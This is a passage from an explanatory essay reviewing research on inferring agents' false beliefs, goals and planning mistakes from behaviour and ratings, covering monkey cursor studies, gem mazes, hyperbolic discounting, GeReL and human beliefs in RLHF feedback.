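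When the experimenters changed the interface for one of the monkeys, its inferred model gradually moved towards the new dynamics. It moved back after they restored the original interface, although some mismatch remained each time. A belief about the cursor should respond to experience in this way, so these shifts are better evidence that the inferred model describes the monkey's belief than a good fit in a single session.

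When Golub and colleagues fitted their models to the cursor's movements instead of the neural activity, the models no longer explained the errors, which is less encouraging for an observer who sees only behaviour. Many patterns of activity produce the same movement of the real cursor but would produce different movements under the monkey's model, and the cursor's path doesn't show which pattern the monkey used. The observer in the lander study has more to work with because the program records the player's presses as well as the lander's movement. But a choice among six actions contains much less information than the activity of tens of neurons.

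### An optimistic forager or a reluctant one

The observer knew the goals of both the players and the monkeys. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Zhengwei Wu, Paul Schrater and Xaq Pitkow instead infer an agent's rewards together with its beliefs about the dynamics of its world. Their simulated animal moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears. It can't see the food, but a coloured light on each box gives an uncertain clue. Food adds 1 to the animal's reward, opening a box subtracts 0.3, and each of the two moves between the boxes subtracts 0.2.

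The agent has several false beliefs. For example, it thinks food appears in the first box with probability 0.20 at each step and disappears with probability 0.10, but the true probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05. The observer sees the colours and the agent's actions but not its changing estimate of whether each box contains food. A procedure called expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating these hidden beliefs and adjusting the parameters that would have produced them.

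After 5,000 steps, the inferred parameters were close to the agent's own but not identical. The fitted agent apparently expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original agent did. This alone would have made it open the boxes too often, but a higher estimated penalty for opening them offset this. When Wu and colleagues simulated an agent with the inferred parameters, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place, and waited similar times between attempts.

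An observer can have trouble distinguishing an animal that expects a lot of food but dislikes opening boxes from one that expects less food but minds the effort less. Wu and colleagues say that more data would reduce the discrepancy, but more data of the same kind would help only if the two animals sometimes behaved differently. Putting the food behind an open door would be more direct, because reluctance to open boxes would not affect what the animal did.

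*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous movement and to observers who cannot see the agent's sensory evidence. This makes it more useful for studying real animals, but the observer must infer more unknowns from the same behaviour.

Pitkow and his colleagues also looked for evidence that does not come from behaviour. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) sets out a way to compare the beliefs that inverse rational control infers with neural activity, and demonstrates it on simulated agents, not on recordings from a brain. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow explains that if the inferred thoughts and the brain's representation of them change in parallel over time, researchers can be more confident in the inference. An abstract by Pitkow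 describes a trial on an artificial neural network that had learned to forage. The researchers inferred its beliefs from its behaviour and found the corresponding activity inside the network. Comparing inferred beliefs with internal activity is a more independent check than measuring an improvement in performance, which might have other causes.

### Players who learn

A player who crashes repeatedly should eventually change her mind about gravity. If an observer fits one D to all her games, the result may fall somewhere between her early and late beliefs and describe neither well. Golub and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a new model to each moving window of 48 trials. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, instead try to learn the rule by which a person's beliefs change:

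θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, states up to t + 1, actions up to t).

Here θ contains the numbers that describe the person's current beliefs, such as how strongly a robot arm responds to a command. A neural network learns f by making the person's actions as probable as possible given the beliefs it predicts for each moment. Every change in θ creates a new planning problem, so Tian and colleagues approximate the dynamics as linear and the rewards as quadratic. A formula then gives the best action, which makes the calculation manageable.

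In simulations, the researchers could compare the predicted beliefs with each learner's actual ones. Some learners adjusted their beliefs after every observation, while others ignored small errors. For both kinds, the predicted beliefs became more accurate as the network fit the learners' actions more closely.

A robot can then use f to teach. Tian and colleagues rewarded the robot for bringing the person's beliefs closer to the truth while interfering as little as possible. In the simulations, it corrected false beliefs faster than the learners did by themselves. It usually stopped interfering once the beliefs were roughly right, but it had to keep interfering with one learner who ignored small errors.

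In another test of the method, people controlled a robot arm by pointing a finger in front of a webcam. They had to move the arm to four places in a diamond pattern, but its software made it drift in one direction. Twelve people provided data on how humans learn the task, and ten others tried it with and without teaching. When teaching, the robot exaggerated the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching than without it.

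Participants did not report significantly more improvement or a better understanding of the robot when it taught them. Tian and colleagues suggest that the trials, of about a minute each, may have been too short for people to notice the difference. The researchers could not observe what participants believed, so they used the quality of the participants' commands as a substitute. This raises the same question as the lander study, because people may have learned to push against a drifting arm without forming a more accurate idea of how it moved.

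It is also unclear how much of the benefit would last. The robot's commands made up half of the combined movement throughout the teaching condition, and the advantage of teaching did not differ significantly between the earlier and later parts of the trials. A test with the teaching switched off would show what people had retained, and asking them to predict the arm's movement would show whether their beliefs had changed.

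Letting beliefs change gives the observer's model more freedom to fit the data, so it can also fit behaviour that has nothing to do with false beliefs. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that if a person plans short-sightedly, the network will learn beliefs that compensate for it. Suppose an operator knows about the drift but corrects it only at the last moment because she doesn't plan ahead. The robot might infer that she hasn't noticed the drift, and exaggerate it to teach her something she already knows.

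## The agent that locks away its own gem: false beliefs beside mistaken goals, plans and actions

The teaching robot would misjudge its short-sighted operator because its model of people includes only one kind of mistake, a false belief about how the arm moves. In Alanqary and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent can confuse its goal, fail to think far enough ahead, or do something other than what it planned, but it always knows what each action does.

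One of their test cases is a maze with three coloured gems, several locked doors, and keys that each work only once. An agent that wants the red gem has to get through two doors. It uses a key on the first door instead of collecting two other keys, then gets stuck at the second. A person watching would probably conclude that it wanted the red gem and planned badly. An observer who assumes the agent plans well would have to infer a different goal, because those moves don't make sense for reaching the red gem.

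### How the modelled agent goes wrong

At each time step, the model draws the agent's current goal g, its plan p, its action a and the next state s from four probability distributions:

goal: P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁, g₀)

plan: P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, gₜ)

action: P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)

next state: T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here g₀ is the agent's real goal. At each step, the agent may swap this goal for a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it wants to spell. Once it has the wrong goal, it returns to the right one with the same probability, which is 0.2 in the version that best fitted people's judgements. The probability that the agent has the wrong goal is therefore 0.39 after three steps and almost 0.50 after ten, so over a long task it would have the wrong goal about half the time. The effect on behaviour is smaller, because the agent consults its goal only when it makes a new plan.

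It makes a new plan when it reaches the end of the old one or finds itself in a situation that the old plan didn't include. It then draws a search budget, the number of future states it may examine before it has to act. The best-fitting budget averages about 18 states. The search favours states with a low value of

f = c + h,

where c is the number of steps needed to reach the state and h is a quick guess at the number still to go. The probability of examining a state is proportional to exp(−f/γ). With the fitted γ of 0.5 for the maze, a state whose f is lower by one step is about seven times as likely to come next. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the plan to the last state it examined.

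In the maze, h is the walking distance to the gem if all the doors were open. The agent knows that doors need keys and applies this rule to every step it examines, but its estimate for the rest of the route ignores the doors. It can head for a door that seems to bring it closer to the gem and realize too late that it needs another key for a second door behind it.

Finally, the agent carries out its planned action 95% of the time. Otherwise, it randomly takes one of the other actions possible in that state.

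### Following the agent one plan at a time

To infer the goal exactly, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of states, actions and plans that could have produced what it saw. Alanqary and colleagues instead approximate the inference with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

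SIPS starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal and an empty plan. When the agent moves, the program extends any plan that doesn't already cover the new step. It then gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted what the agent did. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it copies those and drops the others. So that it can recover if it drops the correct hypothesis, it sometimes proposes a different goal near the agent's latest position, or a new plan from about the point where the old one stopped matching the agent's path.

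SIPS never has to plan further ahead than the agent does, which saves computation and allows it to infer a goal from a plan that was too short-sighted to succeed. In the gem maze, it ranked a simulated agent's true goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the agent's path, compared with 44% for a version of Bayesian IRL that had access to the paths in advance. After three-quarters of the path, the Bayesian IRL version was ahead, 80% to 74%. When five people played instead, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem mazes and 73% of the word-spelling tasks at the three-quarter point.

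### Gems and misspelled words

Alanqary and colleagues tested whether the model's inferences match those of human observers. In the first experiment, they analysed the answers of 18 people who watched 16 animations of the gem maze. Some agents acted efficiently, some locked their gem out of reach, some had to turn back for a key, and some took a few wrong steps. The animations paused at selected points, and at each pause viewers picked the gem or gems they thought the agent most likely wanted.

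The full model's estimates correlated with people's answers at 0.87. When the agent used its key on the first of the two doors, people immediately became confident that it wanted the red gem, although they knew it would never get there. The full model also immediately gave the red gem a high probability. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the red gem's probability and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

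The Boltzmann model's best-fitting value of β for the maze was 0.125, the lowest that Alanqary and colleagues tried. At that value, an agent choosing between a step towards its goal and a step away from it takes the right one only 56% of the time. The model could accommodate bad plans only with a β so low that the agent seemed barely interested in any gem.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched agents stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words from top to bottom. The full model, which now included confused goals, correlated with their answers at 0.86. In one trial, the agent wanted to spell "pear" but built "paer". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Moving the blocks one by one onto a new pile reverses their order and gives "reap" in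 four moves, whereas "pear" takes six.

Alanqary and colleagues also removed each kind of mistake from the model in turn. Without confused goals, it did badly on the misspellings, and without execution errors, it did worst of all in the block task. On the agents that took false steps in the maze, though, models with no planning limit did slightly better than the full model. In the block task, simpler models were slightly ahead of it on both planning mistakes and execution errors, and even the Boltzmann model did well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the mistakes in these plans looked like random slips because they took only one or two actions to undo. An observer may therefore need a separate account of planning only when a mistake has lasting consequences, as in the maze.

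People were better at finding the goal than at explaining the mistake. After each of the last two animations, participants said whether the agent had made a mistake and, if so, described it. When there was no mistake, everyone said so. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the block task, but they correctly identified execution errors only 20% of the time. The sample is small, at most 36 answers for the maze and 54 for the blocks, but the result does not fit well with the conclusion of Alanqary and colleagues that people intuitively distinguish these kinds of mistake. Their main results show that a model containing all three kinds predicts which goals people infer. People could infer the same goals without working out what had gone wrong, like the toddlers who fetched the spoon from the box.

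A later experiment confirms that people readily infer goals that an agent can't reach. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. Before seeing any moves, 95 participants chose a target the player could reach over an impossible one 61% of the time. After the player took a single step towards the impossible target, participants' average confidence in the reachable one fell from 0.56 to 0.24.

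The same people had earlier tried to solve these puzzles themselves, and took about 15 steps on average before they declared an impossible one unsolvable. They knew what each push would do, but they falsely believed a whole sequence of pushes could work because they hadn't searched far enough. The same is true of the agent with the wasted key, so an observer can't infer a false belief about dynamics just from seeing an agent try something impossible.

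### Adding a false belief about what an action does

Alanqary and colleagues state that the agent and the observer share one model of the environment, and list errors in that model among the mistakes they leave for later research. In MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an article about SIPS, Zhi-Xuan hoped that the approach might eventually infer mistaken beliefs as well as mistaken plans.

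Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an agent that replans after a surprise can handle some errors in its model of the environment. But replanning doesn't correct the error. If the agent expects a door to open, finds it still shut and plans again with the same rules, it will push again. The observer can't explain either push because it has only the true rules.

Most of the parts needed to include such a belief already exist. The following version puts them together, but it is a construction, not a tested result. The observer first gives each candidate for the believed dynamics D a prior probability P(D). The other steps become:

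plan: P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, gₜ, D)

action: P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ), chosen from everything the agent could attempt

next state: T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The agent searches for a plan using D, but the true dynamics T determine what happens. Ying and colleagues similarly separate the agent's beliefs about the state from the true state. The observer infers g₀ and D together, as in the locked-door example, while allowing for confused goals, short-sighted plans and slips.

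Candidates for D can come from the preconditions and effects that the program lists for each action. Unlocking a door requires the agent to be next to it with a key, and the result is an open door and one key fewer. If the observer deletes the requirement for a key, the agent believes that it can open doors by pushing them. If it deletes the loss of the key, the agent believes that one key will open every door. Pollack separated the same two kinds of error in the plans of computer users. If the rules contain ten preconditions and effects, deleting one gives ten possible beliefs and deleting two gives 45, which is a manageable list. Konolige and Pollack, in *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, also dropped the assumption that the observer considers the agent's plan correct, but they compared explanations by explicit arguments for and against them instead of by probability.

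The published model would need two changes before it could use a failed push. Its execution errors come only from the actions possible in the current state, so it would have to allow impossible attempts. SIPS also observes only states, so it would have to record each attempt as well as its result.

The search would also need more hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that ten per goal were enough in most of their tests. If a false belief has a prior probability of 0.05, there is a 60% chance that none of ten randomly drawn hypotheses includes it. With 100 per goal, the number Alanqary and colleagues used, the chance falls to 0.6%. The existing methods for recovering lost hypotheses wouldn't help, because they propose new goals and plans but not new beliefs. It would be simplest to include every combination of goal and belief from the start.

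### Four explanations for one lost gem

A simplified maze illustrates what the extended model could distinguish. The agent has one key and wants the red gem. A corridor leads past door 1 to a locked storeroom that contains two more keys. Door 1 opens into a room with an orange gem. Door 2, at the far end of that room, leads to the red gem. The agent should open the storeroom first and use the keys inside on the two doors. Instead, it opens door 1 and has no key left.

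The table shows what to expect if the agent makes only one kind of mistake and doesn't learn from it. The first new task has a single door like door 2, with a gem behind it and a key in plain view across the room. The second is the original maze without the orange gem.

| Why it opened door 1 | Before | Just after | New task: one door, key in view | New task: same maze, no orange gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
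| False belief: thinks door 2 opens without a key | walks to door 1 | walks to door 2 and pushes it | pushes the door and ignores the key | opens door 1 |
| Planning limit: did not think as far as door 2 | walks to door 1, perhaps pausing to plan | approaches door 2 but does not push it | fetches the key | probably opens door 1 |
| Execution error: meant to walk on to the storeroom | walks towards the storeroom, past door 1 | stops at once | fetches the key | goes to the storeroom |
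| Confused goal: took the orange gem for the red one | walks to door 1 | heads for the orange gem, then stops | fetches the key | goes to the storeroom |

Before the agent opens door 1, its path is the same in every row, but a pause might help an observer a little in telling the rows apart. An agent that thinks door 2 will simply open believes its problem is easy, so it has little reason to hesitate. In the Sokoban experiment, players thought for 2.8 seconds on average about an easy target and 7.8 seconds about a hard one. Observers made some use of this cue. Their confidence that a player wanted the easy target was 0.86 after a short pause and 0.75 after a long one. But the model that best matched their answers overall ignored timing.

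After the agent has used its key, the four explanations predict different behaviour. A push on door 2 is the most informative action. An agent with the false belief would push with a probability of 0.95, the fitted reliability for planned actions. The other agents know the push will fail, so they would push only by accident. If they slip 5% of the time and four unplanned attempts are equally likely, that probability is 0.0125. The push is 76 times as likely with the false belief, so seeing it raises the probability of that belief from, say, 0.05 to 0.80.

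That figure is probably too high for a real agent. By the time it reaches door 2, it has no key and nothing better to do, so even an agent that strongly doubted the door would open might push it. The hiker at the stream was hard to interpret for the same reason, and here the agent loses almost nothing by trying. The first new task is a better test because the key gives the agent a reliable alternative, as the stool did for the woman stretching for the cup.

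The second new task separates the agent with a planning limit from those that slipped or confused the gems, but not from one with a false belief, since either problem can lead the agent to door 1 again. The observer needs an easy task to test for false beliefs and a hard one to test for planning limits. Removing the orange gem also prevents a confused agent from repeating its mistake, so an observer who suspects confusion should run the maze once with the orange gem and once without it.

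A false belief about a different rule would change the first row. If the agent thinks a key can be used again, it will also open door 1, but it will see the key disappear there. It then has no reason to walk to door 2 and may stop at once, like the agent that slipped. To interpret what happens after a failure, an observer has to ask which rule the agent might have got wrong and when it would have found out.

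### An agent that learns from the failure

The table assumes that the agent's beliefs stay fixed, but a failed push should change them. Suppose an observer puts the probability that a false belief caused the failure at 0.80 after the push, then sees the agent fetch the key in the first new task. If beliefs never changed, the probability would fall to 0.05. If the agent has an even chance of giving up the belief after one failed push, the probability falls only to 0.67. Doing the new task correctly is weak evidence about an earlier belief unless the observer knows how quickly the agent learns.

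In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about an agent that is still learning to act well. They note that earlier methods, including that of Reddy and colleagues, assume the person's way of choosing stays fixed. Their results are mathematical and do not require the observer to diagnose any particular mistake.

They measure the learner's mistakes by its regret, the total reward it has missed by not acting in the best way from the beginning. In one of their models, the learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply assume that the learner's most recent action in each state is the best one. The reward lost by following this rule is at most the learner's regret plus a constant for each state. An early push on a locked door soon stops mattering, because the learner's later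 actions replace it.

The guarantee covers only which action is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for this broad class of learners, no method can always recover how much the learner values each option. Recovering those values is possible under the stronger assumption that the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule and its estimates of each action's value approach the true values fast enough. Under either assumption, the theory doesn't cover an agent that never gives up its belief about the door. It also doesn't address why the early actions were bad. The learner could overestimate the value of pushing because it is wrong about the door or because it hasn't yet found out how little it likes what lies behind the door.

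### False belief or temptation

Some agents know what an action will do, plan to avoid it, and do it anyway. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines this kind of temptation with false beliefs in a single model. Its agents walk through a small town looking for lunch. They may be wrong about which restaurants are open and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the discount rate.

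Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as a reward comes closer. Suppose k = 1, the Donut Store is worth 10 and the Vegetarian Cafe is worth 20, ignoring the effort of walking. Alice starts four steps from the Donut Store and seven from the cafe, on a route that passes the Donut Store. From there, the donuts are worth 10/5 = 2 and the cafe 20/8 = 2.5, so she sets out for the cafe. Three steps later, the donuts are worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe 20/5 = 4, so she goes in and has donuts instead.

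Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice Naive, because she does not foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated. She predicts that she would stop for donuts on the short route, so she takes a longer route to the cafe.

Both walks have other explanations. Another branch of the Donut Store is closer to the starting point, so Alice may have wanted donuts all along without knowing that the nearer branch was open. Beth's detour passes a closed Noodle Shop, so she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. The model assigns a posterior probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and type of discounting. If Beth was confident that the Noodle Shop was open, she probably valued it highly, but if she knew it was closed, we can't infer from her walk how much she likes noodles.

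In one experiment, 31 people wrote explanations of Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, without knowing what either agent preferred or knew. Both participants and the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation fits the walk only if the values are finely balanced. With the numbers above, Alice sets out for the cafe and then gives in only if the cafe is worth between 16 and 25 to her. If she simply wants donuts and doesn't know about the nearer branch, any value below 16 fits the walk.

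The ranking changed when people had information about the agent's knowledge and habits that the walk itself did not show. In another experiment, the researchers told 120 people that the agent knew all about the restaurants and showed them two earlier trips that suggested it preferred the cafe. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it.

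Evans and colleagues also showed 50 people three trips by one agent, which ended at the Donut Store twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought so too. This shows that many people did not just count the choices, since a count would have favoured donuts. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish that a majority saw a preference for the cafe.

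The beliefs about restaurants in these experiments are beliefs about the state. Alice's naivety is closer to a false belief about ability. She is right about the streets and about what each step does, but she wrongly thinks that setting out along the short route will get her to the cafe, because she mispredicts what she will choose when she reaches the donuts. In the model, this error is in her prediction of her own later actions, not in the transition function, so an observer who added only D would miss it.

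Her next trip could show which mistake she made. If her only problem was not knowing that the nearer Donut Store is open, she will go there once somebody tells her. If the problem was temptation and she hasn't learned from it, she will set out for the cafe by the short route and stop for donuts again. If she has learned, she will take Beth's longer route. An observer who knew nothing about temptation could easily mistake this for a failure to notice the shorter one.

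## People who rate a robot under a false idea of what it can do

People can be wrong about what somebody else's actions will achieve, and this affects how they judge those actions. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean most floors but slips on hardwood and may get stuck there. It cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who thinks it can clean hardwood gives it a low rating for leaving out a room, though an owner who knew about the problem would give it a high one.

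A false belief can also raise a rating. Suppose the robot gets stuck in the living room and slowly cleans it. An owner who thinks it is supposed to clean only one room at a time may be satisfied, although the rest of the house is still dirty.

The observer here is the program that learns from the owner's ratings, which are the behaviour it has to interpret. The believed dynamics D are the owner's idea of what the robot's actions do. If the program assumes this idea is correct, it may infer from the low rating that she wanted the robot to drive into a room where it would get stuck.

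### Inferring preferences and beliefs from ratings

Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, infers the judge's reward function and her believed dynamics, D, together. The reward for each state is a weighted sum of its features, so inferring the reward function means finding the weights w.

To connect these unknowns to the ratings, Gong and Zhang assume that the judge works out what the robot should do, given her reward function and D. This gives a probability π(a | s) for each action, by the Boltzmann rule. She then compares the robot's actions with what she expected:

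expected rating = γmax × [π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n).

Here γmax is the highest possible rating and n is the number of actions. If the highest rating is 5 and the judge gave each of four actions a probability of 0.9, the expected rating is 4.5. If she instead gave one of them, turning away from the living room, a probability of 0.1, the expected rating falls to 2.6. Actual ratings vary randomly around the expected rating.

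The exact posterior over w and D is too complicated to calculate, so GeReL uses variational inference. This method takes a simpler distribution, q, and adjusts it to be as close as possible to the posterior. The program does this by maximising

L(q) = E[log p(ratings, runs, w, D) − log q(w, D)],

where E is the average over q. In each round it draws samples of w and D from q, works out what a judge with those preferences and beliefs would expect the robot to do, and predicts her ratings. It then shifts q towards the samples that predicted the real ratings well.

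Gong and Zhang treat w and D as independent within q to make the calculation easier. But at the locked door, the agent's likely belief depended on its goal, and q cannot represent that dependence. The program may therefore return one plausible combination of preferences and beliefs without showing that another would also fit.

The researchers first tested GeReL on simulated judges in a 7 × 7 grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One judge thought "up" and "down" were reversed, and the other had all four directions mixed up. The table shows how far each method's learned rewards were from the true ones.

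| Method | Allows for false beliefs | Error when up and down are reversed | Error when all directions are mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | yes | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Adapted earlier method that also learns both | yes | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| GeReL with D fixed at the true dynamics | no | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | no | 23.3 | 28.0 |

When up and down were reversed, the estimates from the two methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true rewards. A judge who wants the robot at the top of the grid, and thinks "down" will take it there, rates "down" highly. A program that assumes she knows what "down" does infers that she wants the robot at the bottom. These judges rated the robot the way GeReL assumes, so the experiment doesn't show that people rate robots that way.

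### The robot with the umbrella

Gong and Zhang then asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee for someone in an office. When it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but holding the umbrella may make it spill the coffee. Twenty people rated a humanoid robot and 20 rated a mobile robot that did not look human. Excluding careless responses left 12 people in each group.

The researchers had decided that the humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee, but participants expected the reverse. On a five-point scale, participants rated how much the umbrella would raise the risk of a spill at 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the mobile robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). They answered these questions before watching the robot, so their answers could be used to check what GeReL inferred from their later ratings of the robot.

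GeReL inferred both differences correctly. The version that assumed people knew the true risk of a spill got their preferences backwards, inferring that they cared more about the mobile robot getting wet.

For example, suppose a spill has a penalty of 10, and people's ratings suggest that they find using the umbrella about as bad as letting the robot get wet. If they think the humanoid has a 0.5 chance of spilling the coffee while using the umbrella, the penalty for its getting wet must be 5. If they think the mobile robot has a 0.3 chance, the penalty for its getting wet must be 3. A program that uses the true chances, say 0.2 for the humanoid and 0.6 for the mobile robot, calculates penalties of 2 and 6 from the same ratings.

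The result comes from comparing two small groups and doesn't show how well GeReL recovers one person's preferences. Participants also had no way to know what risk the researchers had chosen for each robot, so the study gives little evidence of how wrong people are about real robots. Gong and Zhang showed each person only seven runs because GeReL assumes that D stays the same, and people might have learned from watching more.

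### Planning a route for an elf

A larger study tested whether changing people's beliefs about the dynamics changes their feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people to help an elf, Elfie, plan routes to a cookie across grids full of holes. Participants never saw Elfie walk a route, so they could not learn from her success or failure.

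The researchers calculated the best routes under two sets of rules. On stable ground, Elfie could safely walk beside a hole. On slippery ground, each tile beside a hole gave her a one-in-three chance of slipping into it. She lost 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole, and gained 10 for reaching the cookie. The expected loss from each tile beside a hole was therefore about 33 points on slippery ground, which would justify a long detour that would only waste steps on stable ground.

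Each participant worked with either grassy or icy maps, chosen at random. They first rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two routes and drew a route of their own. They then received one of two messages, also chosen at random. One began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and said that Elfie would not slip at the edges. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and said that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The messages described the ground without recommending a route, to avoid telling people what to do. Participants then rated again how likely Elfie was to slip if she walked along the edge.

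They gave feedback in three games, with five scored rounds of each. In one game they chose between two routes, and in another they corrected a route by dragging points on it. In the third they placed up to five obstacles, which stopped Elfie's plan and made her replan the rest. The researchers scored each person's feedback by comparing the resulting routes with the best ones for each kind of ground:

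score = (distance from stable-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2.

The distances measure how much the shapes of two routes differ, and 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that follows the edge of the map. A high score means cautious feedback. Someone whose routes were 100 from the stable-ground routes and 20 from the slippery-ground routes would score 102.5, and swapping those distances would lower the score to 22.5.

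Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the message's effect on feedback came through people's beliefs about the ground. They estimated the effect of the message on rated danger (a) and the relation between rated danger and feedback (b), then multiplied the two to get the indirect effect. The rest of the message's effect is the direct effect. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

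| Effect | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring message on rated danger (a) | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Higher rated danger on cautious feedback (b) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Message on cautious feedback through rated danger (a × b) | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Message on cautious feedback by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The 95% interval for the indirect effect was −0.92 to −0.29 on grass and −0.55 to −0.15 on ice. The difference between the two kinds of map was not significant. Adding the last two rows shows that the reassuring message made feedback less cautious by about one standard deviation on both kinds of map.

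Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, this is good evidence that the messages changed people's feedback. The evidence that they did so by changing people's beliefs is weaker, because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. A nervous person, for example, might both rate the edge as more dangerous and choose longer routes. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting for people's first ratings and the routes they had drawn. The direct effect of the messages may include beliefs that a single five-point question missed, or people may have done what they thought was expected of them.

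The results did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not solve the problem. However, a study of this size could have missed a small difference. Almost all participants (97.2%) were affiliated with Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. The messages were much starker than most misunderstandings about real machines, and the grids were simpler than real tasks.

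Neither message was true or false, because Elfie never walked anywhere. The study shows that feedback depends on what people believe, so it would mislead a program that assumed different dynamics. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a program on the feedback, so they could not measure how wrong its rewards would be or whether a method like GeReL would correct them. They have published their data, so other researchers could try this. Those researchers could tell the program that the ground is stable, give it the feedback of people who had read the warning, and see whether it inferred that these people disliked short routes or that they believed the edges were slippery.

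### Judging how well a car will drive

A judge who knows what each action does can still be wrong about which actions a robot will choose. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour, often choices between two examples. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. A judge who overrates the car may prefer that road, and training may then teach the car to take it, causing the car to drive off the edge. Alice makes a similar mistake, but about her own later choices.

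Dandekar and colleagues model the judge's choice between two sections of driving with the Boltzmann rule. The value of a section is the discounted sum of the advantages of its actions, and an action's advantage is how much better it is than what the car would do on average in the same state. They calculate the advantages using the driving that the judge expects, whereas an earlier model assumed the car would drive perfectly from then on.

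They define the ideal belief as one that would lead to the best trained car, given the comparisons the judge has to make. If the car can never learn to drive perfectly, the judge should not assume that it will. If she misjudges the value of one action by δ, compared with the ideal belief, the trained car's expected total reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a δ of 2, the loss is at most 20. If there are several errors, δ is the largest. This limit is for the worst case, in which the car spends all its time in the misjudged state. If it spends 5% of its discounted time there, the loss from that error is at most 1. An error too small to change which action the judge prefers causes no loss. The proof assumes that the judge compares single steps without random error and that the car learns a separate action for each state, so it doesn't directly cover systems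 that generalise across states.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated judges and agents in a grid with cliffs. Each agent acted randomly some fraction of the time, and each judge assumed a value for that fraction. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Judge's assumption | Agent never acts randomly | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
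| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, which did better when it was assumed never to do so. Agents whose judges overrated them learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell. But underrating a good agent could lower its reward more. Assuming that a perfect agent acted randomly 30% of the time reduced its reward from 7.92 to 1.71, while assuming that the most erratic agent was perfect reduced its reward only from −7.36 to −8.45. The balance would presumably change if the penalty for falling were larger or the safe route were shorter.

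A test with 259 participants used videos of a simulated car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each pair showing one faster and one more cautious example of legal driving. After attention checks and balancing the groups, the analysis included 138 people and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

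People who had watched the crash favoured more cautious driving than those who had watched the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Assuming no ties, a random person from the crash group would favour more cautious driving than a random person from the other group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

The crash may have lowered people's opinion of this car, or it may have made them more nervous about driving in general. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 score the answers. Answers from people who had watched the crash suggested more concern about safety. But people who have just watched a car crash will probably mention steering, whether or not they expect the car to crash again. Showing another group a crash by a different car would help separate the two explanations.

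### Mistaking what the robot did

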